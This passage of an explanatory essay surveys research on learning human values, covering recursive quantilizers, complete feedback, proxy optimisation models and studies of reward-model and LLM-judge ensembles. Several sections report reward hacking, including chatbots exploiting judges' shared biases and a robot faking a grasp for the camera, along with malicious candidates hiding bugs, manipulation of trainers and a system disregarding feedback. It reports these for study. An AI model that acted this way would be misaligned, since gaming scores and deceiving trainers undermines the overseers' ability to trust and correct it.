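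Scoring rules here judge other scoring rules, so a single process covers every level. Nadia could object to an answer, a scoring rule or the way a candidate chooses scoring rules. Each objection counts against the candidates involved and against any starting population that tends to produce them. The starting population matters a lot because the process can settle on many different final populations, some of which would be crazy.

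Demski says this design fails in two ways. He considers the more serious failure to be that it can't reinterpret feedback, because someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the weights of the starting populations, and that translation never changes. If the candidates later work out that Nadia was under pressure from her manager, her 12 reluctant acceptances still count as much as before.

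The design may also shield part of the process from criticism. Malicious candidates in the starting population could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. The malicious candidates would be gone by the time the population stabilised, so criticism of the final candidates wouldn't apply to them. People could search the starting population and remove the malicious candidates one by one, but the machine wouldn't learn to recognise others like them.

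*Recursive Quantilizers II*, published a few weeks later, tries to fix both problems. The candidates are now systems that answer questions, including questions about how to judge other candidates. In the first round, people supply the safe options and a simple scoring rule that takes their feedback literally. In later rounds, the surviving candidates supply the scoring rules, which are supposed to be better at working out what people meant.

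Suppose Nadia says never to accept a shift that her manager asks for in person. Candidates that would accept such a shift do badly in the first round. In later rounds, the scoring rules might make an exception for a night when a bus crash fills the emergency department and she would want to go in. If she dislikes an exception, she can say so, and her objection will shape the first round and every round after it. Demski hopes that people can always get the machine's attention this way, while the machine remains free to reinterpret what they say.

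The ideal version assumes that people supply all their feedback before the process begins. In practice they would want to see some results first, so Demski suggests alternating between rounds of improvement and new feedback. This is risky because a half-trained system could conclude with high confidence that people were mistaken about something important, and then disregard their later feedback. He would therefore often restart from scratch early in training, with the new feedback included.

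The result resembles HCH, but in HCH the person's own skill limits what the tree can do. Recursive quantilization lets people criticise how humans deliberate, and the machine tries to improve on it. If people considered HCH the ideal way to reason, the machine should end up reasoning much like HCH.

### Why Demski came to doubt quantilizers

By the end of the same post, Demski suspects that quantilizers are the wrong place to start, because using them repeatedly may destroy the safety they were meant to provide. If each round chooses from the top tenth of the previous round's output, the maximum risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, and three rounds leave no protection.

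The risk might not build up like this if the candidates get better at spotting disasters. One suggestion in the comments is to require each round to be about half as risky as the last. If the first round carried a 1% risk, the second would add 0.5% and the third 0.25%, so the total would never exceed 2%. But the machine would have to rely on earlier candidates to estimate these risks, and a single bad estimate could let a disaster through.

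Demski also worries about how rare good candidates are. Suppose that in a million random candidates, one has values like ours and fifty have values that are just as coherent but would be catastrophic. To have much hope of finding the good one, the machine has to choose from about the top millionth. The formula then caps the probability of catastrophe at 50, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. The commenter proposes starting with a candidate that is already good and searching only among others close to it. That requires a careful definition of "close", because a candidate could give almost exactly the same answers as the original while preferring successors with the opposite values.

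### Letting the trainer make any correction

Demski's later posts move away from quantilizers. Some posts in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity* are about meaning, which matters here because a machine that reinterprets what people say needs some idea of what makes an interpretation correct.

*Complete Feedback* (2024) returns to logical induction, in which traders bet on statements and the prices are the machine's credences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can influence the machine only through its rewards and observations. Demski calls this partial feedback, and argues that it always leaves some dangerous hypotheses the trainer can't rule out, such as the one about the button. With complete feedback, the trainer can add any trader she likes to the market. If one trader's bets amount to treating Nadia's approval as the goal, she can add another that works out those bets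 and bets against them.

A machine like this would also respond to feedback it expected. If it predicted that Nadia would tell it tomorrow to stop accepting shifts, it would stop today. This is useful when the prediction is right, but dangerous if the machine can influence what she says. So Demski wants people to teach it which feedback is legitimate. It would accept the feedback it had already received, but it wouldn't trust future feedback it could get only by manipulating her.

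Demski argues that complete feedback is necessary for safety but far from sufficient. The trainer still has to notice the dangerous traders, and a trader may gain influence by manipulating people into making its predictions come true. When one reader asked for the mathematics, Demski agreed that the idea deserved a better explanation.

Another reader found the post confusing because the market contains beliefs, whereas a machine's willingness to accept correction seems to depend on its desires. Demski replied that beliefs and desires are hard to separate. A widely trusted forecast of a bank run can cause one, so even a system trained only to make accurate predictions could learn to use its predictions as actions. The latest post in his sequence, from 2025, is about merging prediction and evidence.

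### Adding up partial preferences

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong set out a more concrete plan. He starts with partial preferences, the limited comparisons that people make in their heads. Nadia pictures a Saturday in the park with her sons and a Saturday on the ward, and the park seems nicer. The rest of her life stays in the background, so she hasn't compared two complete futures. Armstrong would collect many such comparisons, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that she could answer without changing much as a person. He would then put the comparisons on a common scale, weight them and combine them into a utility function.

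Suppose Nadia's desire for time with her sons has a weight of 6 and favours refusing a shift. Her desire for the extra money has a weight of 3 and her reluctance to let colleagues down has a weight of 4. Both favour accepting, so accepting wins by 7 to 6. But people also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. If Nadia wishes her reluctance to let colleagues down affected her half as much, its weight falls to 2, and refusing wins by 6 to 5.

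Armstrong aims for a result that is good enough to avoid terrible outcomes, and he knows that the method involves some arbitrary choices. He doesn't expect it to uncover a utility function that was already in Nadia's head. He also doesn't want to wait for her to reach reflective equilibrium, because he fears what she might lose in the process.

Demski described learning normativity as groundwork for Armstrong's agenda, but added that Armstrong might disagree. Armstrong believes that a Bayesian learner can avoid many problems if people start it with the right information. Demski doesn't see how people could supply all that information before someone works out how such a learner can generalise from criticism of its own hypotheses. Armstrong's method ends with a utility function, and its designers choose much of the procedure for producing it. Demski would let Nadia criticise that procedure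 too, for example by objecting to the common scale on which it compared her sons with her overtime.

The "miktotelic" proposal, named from the Greek words for "mixed" and "end", is simpler than either. It blends many simple values into one complex goal. Because each value has some influence, a machine whose goal combines health, money, friendship and honesty is less likely to sacrifice one of them entirely than a machine whose goal is money alone. But the result depends on how the values are combined. If the machine adds up the scores, and money can score up to 1,000 while the others stop at 10, the total will depend almost entirely on money. Nadia could fix this by capping the money score, but the blend itself gives the machine no way to learn from her correction that it should check the other values too.

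## Does combining proxies work, and what are the alternatives?

Nadia's assistant had three proxies for what she wants, and each was wrong in its own way. Combining proxies works best in this situation, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. But suppose Nadia made her choices, stated her wishes and answered the questions behind the model of her reflection during one exhausting winter. All three proxies may then understate how much she likes her job, and neither combining them nor adding more evidence from the same winter will correct that shared mistake.

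A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the assistant scores weekend plans out of 100, and each proxy's score has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 points. If it averages J proxies whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

10 × √(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

| Number of proxies | Typical error if mistakes are independent (ρ = 0) | Typical error if half the variance is shared (ρ = 0.5) |
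|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.1 |

Combining enough proxies would make the error as small as we liked if their mistakes were independent, but when half the variance is shared, the error never falls below 7.07. Most of the improvement then comes from the first few proxies.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies what happens when a machine also searches for high scores. The more options it looks through, the more likely it is to find one that all the proxies overrate. For example, among 1,000 equally good plans with normally distributed errors, the plan that scores highest on a single proxy would look, on average, 32 points better than it is. With 100 independent proxies the gap would be 3 points, but with 100 proxies that share half their variance it would be 23.

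They also prove that comparing the scores can't reveal an error that all the proxies share. If every proxy overrates a plan by 5 points, the scores look just as they would if the plan were 5 points better. So agreement between proxies should reassure us only if we have some other reason to think their mistakes are independent. Information about shared errors has to come from outside the scores, and in Demski's proposal it comes from people's criticisms. For example, Nadia can tell the assistant about her exhausting winter, but only if she has noticed how it affected her.

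### Leaving out something that matters

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a model of a different problem, in which a proxy accurately measures some of the things that matter and omits the rest. They describe the world as a list of features, where more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level.

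Maximising a proxy that counts only some features reduces every other feature to its lowest level. As long as an ignored feature is above that level, the maximiser can get a higher score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, explains this with an example that has two features. We can take them to be Nadia's income, x, and her time with her sons, y. Her true utility is x + y, and she can have any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither feature is negative. She starts with 3 of each. Here is one path her life might take if the assistant tries only to raise her income:

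| Stage | Income | Time with her sons | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The assistant uses up spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| It starts to trade time for income | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| It keeps trading | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Highest possible income | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy works well, and anyone who checked after the first step would have been pleased with it. (The best she could do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.)

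Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when maximising a proxy must end in harm. They proposed a mathematical condition called compactness, which roughly means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually run out of resources or true utility falls below whatever level you have chosen. Under this condition, the harm can be arbitrarily large if a feature the proxy ignores can fall low enough.

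Neth points out that it may not be able to. If Nadia starts with 2 of each feature, maximising her income raises her utility from 4 to 4.25, because her time with her sons can't go below zero. Compactness also rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value, but a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some ignored feature is above its minimum today and every possible situation with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. If so, maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they are now. The condition holds when Nadia starts with 3 of each, since the best she can do without any time for her sons is 4.25, but it fails when she starts with 2 of each. To apply it, we need to know only which situations are better than today's, so it also works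 for people whose preferences have gaps. But the result covers only where the process ends, not how soon the trouble starts, and the model leaves out uncertainty.

Using several proxies can help, but Neth warns that they may all miss a feature that nobody can measure. In the example, even a rough measure of the missing feature makes a big difference. If the assistant counts Nadia's time with her sons at half its true weight, it chooses 3.74 for income and 2.74 for time. Her true utility is then 6.47, which is close to the best possible. This result depends on each extra unit of income taking more time than the last. If each unit took the same amount of time, the assistant might still give up all her time with her sons. Including everything important may therefore matter more than getting the weights right. This favours learning from criticism, because Nadia can easily say "you've forgotten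 my sons" but would find it harder to give the correct weight for them.

Neth also considers using a proxy until things get worse, then stopping and choosing a better one. That would have saved Nadia most of her losses, but only if she had noticed them. Her sons might take years to become distant, and when they did, she might blame adolescence.

### Panels of judges

The closest thing to an experiment on combining proxies comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train a chatbot to get high scores from it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the chatbot raises its scores without giving better answers.

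In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested combinations of several reward models, using the scores of a much larger one to measure true quality. With a single reward model, quality rose and then fell during training. Cautious combinations, such as using the lowest score from any of the models, did much to prevent the fall. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combinations worked better when the models' training differed from the earliest stage onward, rather than only in the last stage. But some reward hacking remained because all the models made the same mistakes. For example, they all gave higher scores to answers written as lists, so the chatbot learned to write lists.

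Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, has since measured how much independent information a panel of language models contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the models had made independent mistakes, allowing for some pairs being harder than others, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent judges. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

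Kohli calculates that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. As in the table above, J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. The models were scored against majority opinion, so some of their "mistakes" may have been defensible readings that they shared. But the figure was just as low when the models chose the better of two answers.

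Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time about which of two answers was better, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones gave it more independent information, but on one of the two question sets the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than these three alone, so extra judges help only if they are also reasonably good.

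The results are mixed when developers train a model on a panel's scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a reason for optimism: its 2026 proof shows that averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, and at what rate. In practice, the panels often disappoint:

| Source | What happened |
|---|---|
| *EvoLM* (2026) | Training with one judge gave a score of 69.3%, against 66.2–67.7% for five ways of combining five judges |
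| *Rationale Matters* (2026) | Combining reward models consistently made results worse, because they gave the learner conflicting signals |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) | A panel made training smoother, but the panel's scores eventually kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell |

In the last of these, the learner found patterns of bad reasoning that most of the judges approved of, as we would expect from the calculation about shared errors.

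How the judges are combined also matters. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain average of judges did no better than the best single judge. A panel that gave more weight to confident judges and dropped the cases the judges disagreed on most beat each individual judge on tests of medicine and science. By contrast, Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of weighting five judges and found none that clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers to maths problems. Their panel did modestly better than single judges on average, and it overrated its choices much less.

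Dropping disputed cases is sensible when a question has an answer that someone can look up, but Nadia most needs help with the cases where her choices and her words disagree. If the assistant ignored those cases, it would mainly learn things about her that it could have guessed about anyone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also gives a recent example of the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Researchers trained a small model to answer medical questions by rewarding it for covering the points on a checklist. According to one judge, its coverage rose by 5.5 points while its score on criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the judge came from the same family as the one used in training, the scores showed the same reversal but less of the damage, with a fall of only 8.2 points.

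These experiments test only part of what Demski proposed. The panels give scores, but nobody explains to the learner why a judge is unreliable or corrects the lesson it draws from the explanation. The results do show that we can't replace this criticism by collecting more proxies.

### Wrong by what standard?

Researchers could tell that these panels had failed because they had something to check them against, such as the answers to maths problems. Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, thinks there is no similar check for human values. A person is a physical system, and anyone who infers preferences from it has to decide which behaviour to count and what to do when the person contradicts herself. Different reasonable decisions lead to different preferences, and Steiner denies that any one of these sets of preferences is the person's "True Values". That seems to leave us unable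 to call an answer wrong. It also makes Goodhart's law hard to state, because stating it involves comparing a proxy with the thing it stands for.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner proposes comparing sets of inferred values with each other rather than with a person's true values. One reasonable model of Nadia might describe her as a devoted nurse who feels guilty about her sons, and another as a devoted mother whose manager bullies her. Both models predict that she wouldn't want to miss a son's birthday for a routine shift, but they might disagree completely about a drug that would stop her missing her sons. Someone who believes in true values would expect one model to be right about the drug. Steiner thinks that the idea of her preferences stops making sense in strange enough situations, and that a machine should avoid putting her in them.

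Steiner lists other ways a machine could go wrong, none of which assumes that true values exist. It might model people in a way they object to, or settle a disagreement between models in a way they dislike. For example, Nadia could complain that the assistant had judged her by what she agreed to in front of her colleagues. This approach is circular, because the machine has to infer how she wants it to make inferences about her. Steiner thinks the circularity is acceptable, and it is hard to see how anyone could avoid it.

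This is a workable answer, but it has drawbacks. One reader pointed out that the future always differs from the past, especially if machines are inventing new technology, so a machine may have no familiar options to retreat to. Another thought that giving up true values makes Goodhart's problem worse, because a target that is already hard to hit doesn't become easier to hit if it doesn't exist. And if every acceptable model of a cruel man's values counted his cruelty as good, Steiner's comparison would give us no grounds for saying that he was mistaken about his own values. Demski allows slightly more scope for saying so, because a judgement that every present model shares can still be criticised later, but only if somebody thinks of the criticism.

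### What has to stay fixed

A reader called Bunthut saw a tension in Demski's plan for a learner that can revise any of its beliefs. Demski also wants a formal theory of such a learner, but the learner could not revise the assumptions of that theory. If it could revise everything, no principle of rationality would constrain it, and it might do anything physically possible.

Demski replied with his comparison to computer hardware, and added that some learners have more fixed in them than others. Solomonoff induction can learn almost any pattern, but it can never learn that Bayes's rule is the wrong way to choose between hypotheses. A bare computer has no such rule built in, but it doesn't learn anything until someone programs it. Demski is looking for something in between. Bunthut partly accepted this, saying that our neurons keep learning in their own way whether or not we approve of it in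 theory. However, a machine might be able to move to different hardware, and might need to if there were reason to distrust its own.

Bunthut also asked what ensures that a learner is still learning about the same thing after it revises its ideas. Many young children believe that the words of their own language are the real words for things, and once they outgrow this belief, they find it hard to explain what they used to believe. "What Nadia really wants" could be a similarly confused idea, and if a machine cleared up the confusion, the revised idea might no longer refer to anything she cares about.

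Demski replied that we can understand a confused idea through how people use it. A child who talks about the "real word" expects one correct answer, which a parent can give, and corrects people who use another word. Bunthut objected that we call an idea confused because it has no consistent use to describe. Demski's answer seems good enough in practice, because people can discuss what their friends really want, and correct each other, without a definition. But it doesn't guarantee that two careful people would clear up the idea in the same way.

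Another reader suggested giving up on levels and revising beliefs the way a crew might rebuild a ship, replacing one plank at a time while standing on the others. Demski didn't object to circular reasoning itself, but he said that philosophers who rely on it usually bring in a fixed measure of how well beliefs fit together, and that this measure then can't be revised.

### Judging how to judge

Rohin Shah raised a more practical doubt about Demski's proposal in the Alignment Newsletter. The machine needs good feedback about how to reason, and about how to reason about reasoning. Shah suspected that people are bad at giving it, because when they think in the abstract they often overlook things that would be obvious in a particular case.

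Nadia noticed the flaw in the rule about pressure only when she saw the rule applied to her sons' vaccinations. This suggests a partial reply to Shah, that a machine can show people what their general advice would lead to before relying on it. This check works less well at higher levels, where a small change to how the machine learns could affect thousands of decisions that nobody has time to look at.

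People can also misjudge a particular case. Steiner mentions an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot to pick up a ball by choosing between videos of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so it only looked like it was holding the ball. Steiner suggests making evaluations so thorough that faking a good result is harder for the machine than producing one. If you reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring you, they may learn to tear it into smaller pieces, but you can inspect the whole pool before you reward them. This works as long as you understand what the dolphins or the machine are doing.

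Shah also doubted that a machine needs to learn at every level. He thought that if it had a decent idea of what it means to be helpful and to accept correction, it could probably manage with an imperfect way of interpreting feedback. For example, he suspected that Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, works well mainly because it stops a machine from being certain about what any one choice means.

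Demski wrote that copying people's judgement would get a machine "99% of the way", but that whether this is enough for safety is a separate question. He also agreed that most of the benefit comes from learning at a few levels. The remaining disagreement is about what the last 1% contains. In the example of Nadia's income and time, a slightly wrong weight can do very little harm, while a missing feature can do more harm than all the good the machine did for her. Shah's view is reasonable if people can keep correcting the machine and it doesn't optimise too hard. It is less reassuring about a machine that makes large, irreversible decisions.

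### Do researchers say what they mean by values?

Other critics agree that a utility function is a poor description of what people care about, but don't conclude that machines should learn from criticism at every level. Some think AI researchers have barely asked what values are.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started with 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential works on training AI with human preferences or feedback. They ranked these by citations and kept 94 that treated values as a central subject. Then they read each one with a list of questions, such as whether it treated value as one thing or many, and whether it assumed values could be measured.

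The researchers expected papers about aligning AI with human values to discuss what values are, but so few did that they had to add a question about it. Most of the 94 papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute, which can reduce something complicated to a choice between two answers. The sample exaggerates this reliance because the researchers found the papers by starting from work on preferences, but that less easily explains why so many papers lacked a definition.

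Smart and colleagues also note that researchers increasingly use language models in place of human judges, and worry that this will leave people with fewer ways to object. The experiments with panels give this worry some support. If people no longer check the judges, and the judges make the same mistakes, those mistakes may go unnoticed. But the review describes problems more than it offers a method. It outlines other theories of value, including the view that love, knowledge, piety and justice are each good in themselves. A designer who adopted that view would still have to find out how much each of these goods matters to Nadia, and what she does when they conflict.

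### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and needn't aim at anyone's complete values. They think everyone the machine affects should have a say in negotiating those standards. Different machines could then serve people with very different aims, within limits that most people accept.

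We already treat people in much this way. Nadia doesn't need to know what a patient wants from life before she gives him an injection. She checks his name and allergies, explains what she is doing and asks for his consent. These rules protect patients from nurses who misjudge them, including nurses who mean well. An assistant could follow similar rules without deciding whether Nadia would be happier as a painter. It could keep her secrets, turn down work she has told it not to accept, and ask before doing anything she can't undo.

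Limiting what a machine may do also limits the damage from a bad proxy. An assistant that may only answer requests about shifts has few ways to sacrifice other parts of her life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach seems the most practical alternative for the machines people use today.

But even with role norms, the assistant has to learn which shifts Nadia would want and what counts as pressure from her manager. It also has to apply rules to cases that nobody considered when writing them. For example, "Ask before doing anything she can't undo" is hard to apply to shifts, because she can never get a missed Saturday back. People who negotiate norms can be selfish or badly informed, and the least powerful may get little say. So the agreed rules are themselves a proxy for what would be fair, and someone needs a way to criticise them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are closer to Demski here than they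 first appear, since an agreement that people can renegotiate is also a standard that nobody treats as final.

### Thick models of value

In December 2025 Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed "thick" models of value. A description is thick if it includes the reasons and social setting that make sense of an action. They think utility functions, preference rankings and plain written instructions make it too hard to tell a lasting value from a passing wish, or to work out what a value implies in a new situation. A thick model would have a structure for representing these differences. They want institutions such as markets and regulators to use such models too, because a machine that faithfully carries out a company's goals can still do harm if those goals are bad for everyone else.

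"Nadia prefers Saturdays off" is a thin description. A thicker one might be that she wants unhurried time with her sons, because that is when the younger one tells her what is worrying him. An assistant with only the thin description might refuse a Saturday shift and fill the day with errands. With the thicker one, it could see that a free Wednesday afternoon might do just as well, and that a Saturday at a noisy theme park might give them little chance to talk.

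Edelman had already tried to collect descriptions of this sort. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, including one for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed each person to find the values behind their opinion. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. About 89% felt that the process represented them well. It is encouraging that people could do this on such a divisive subject, but feeling represented doesn't show that the model understood them, or that the values they called wiser were better.

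Thick models require learning more about people than the other alternatives do. The assistant would have to find out why Nadia wants her Saturdays, and she may not know. It would also have to decide that her love of her sons is a lasting value and that her wish to please her manager is not. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because her behaviour alone doesn't show which of her motives she would stand by. A richer description includes more details that Nadia can correct, but also more that the assistant can get wrong.
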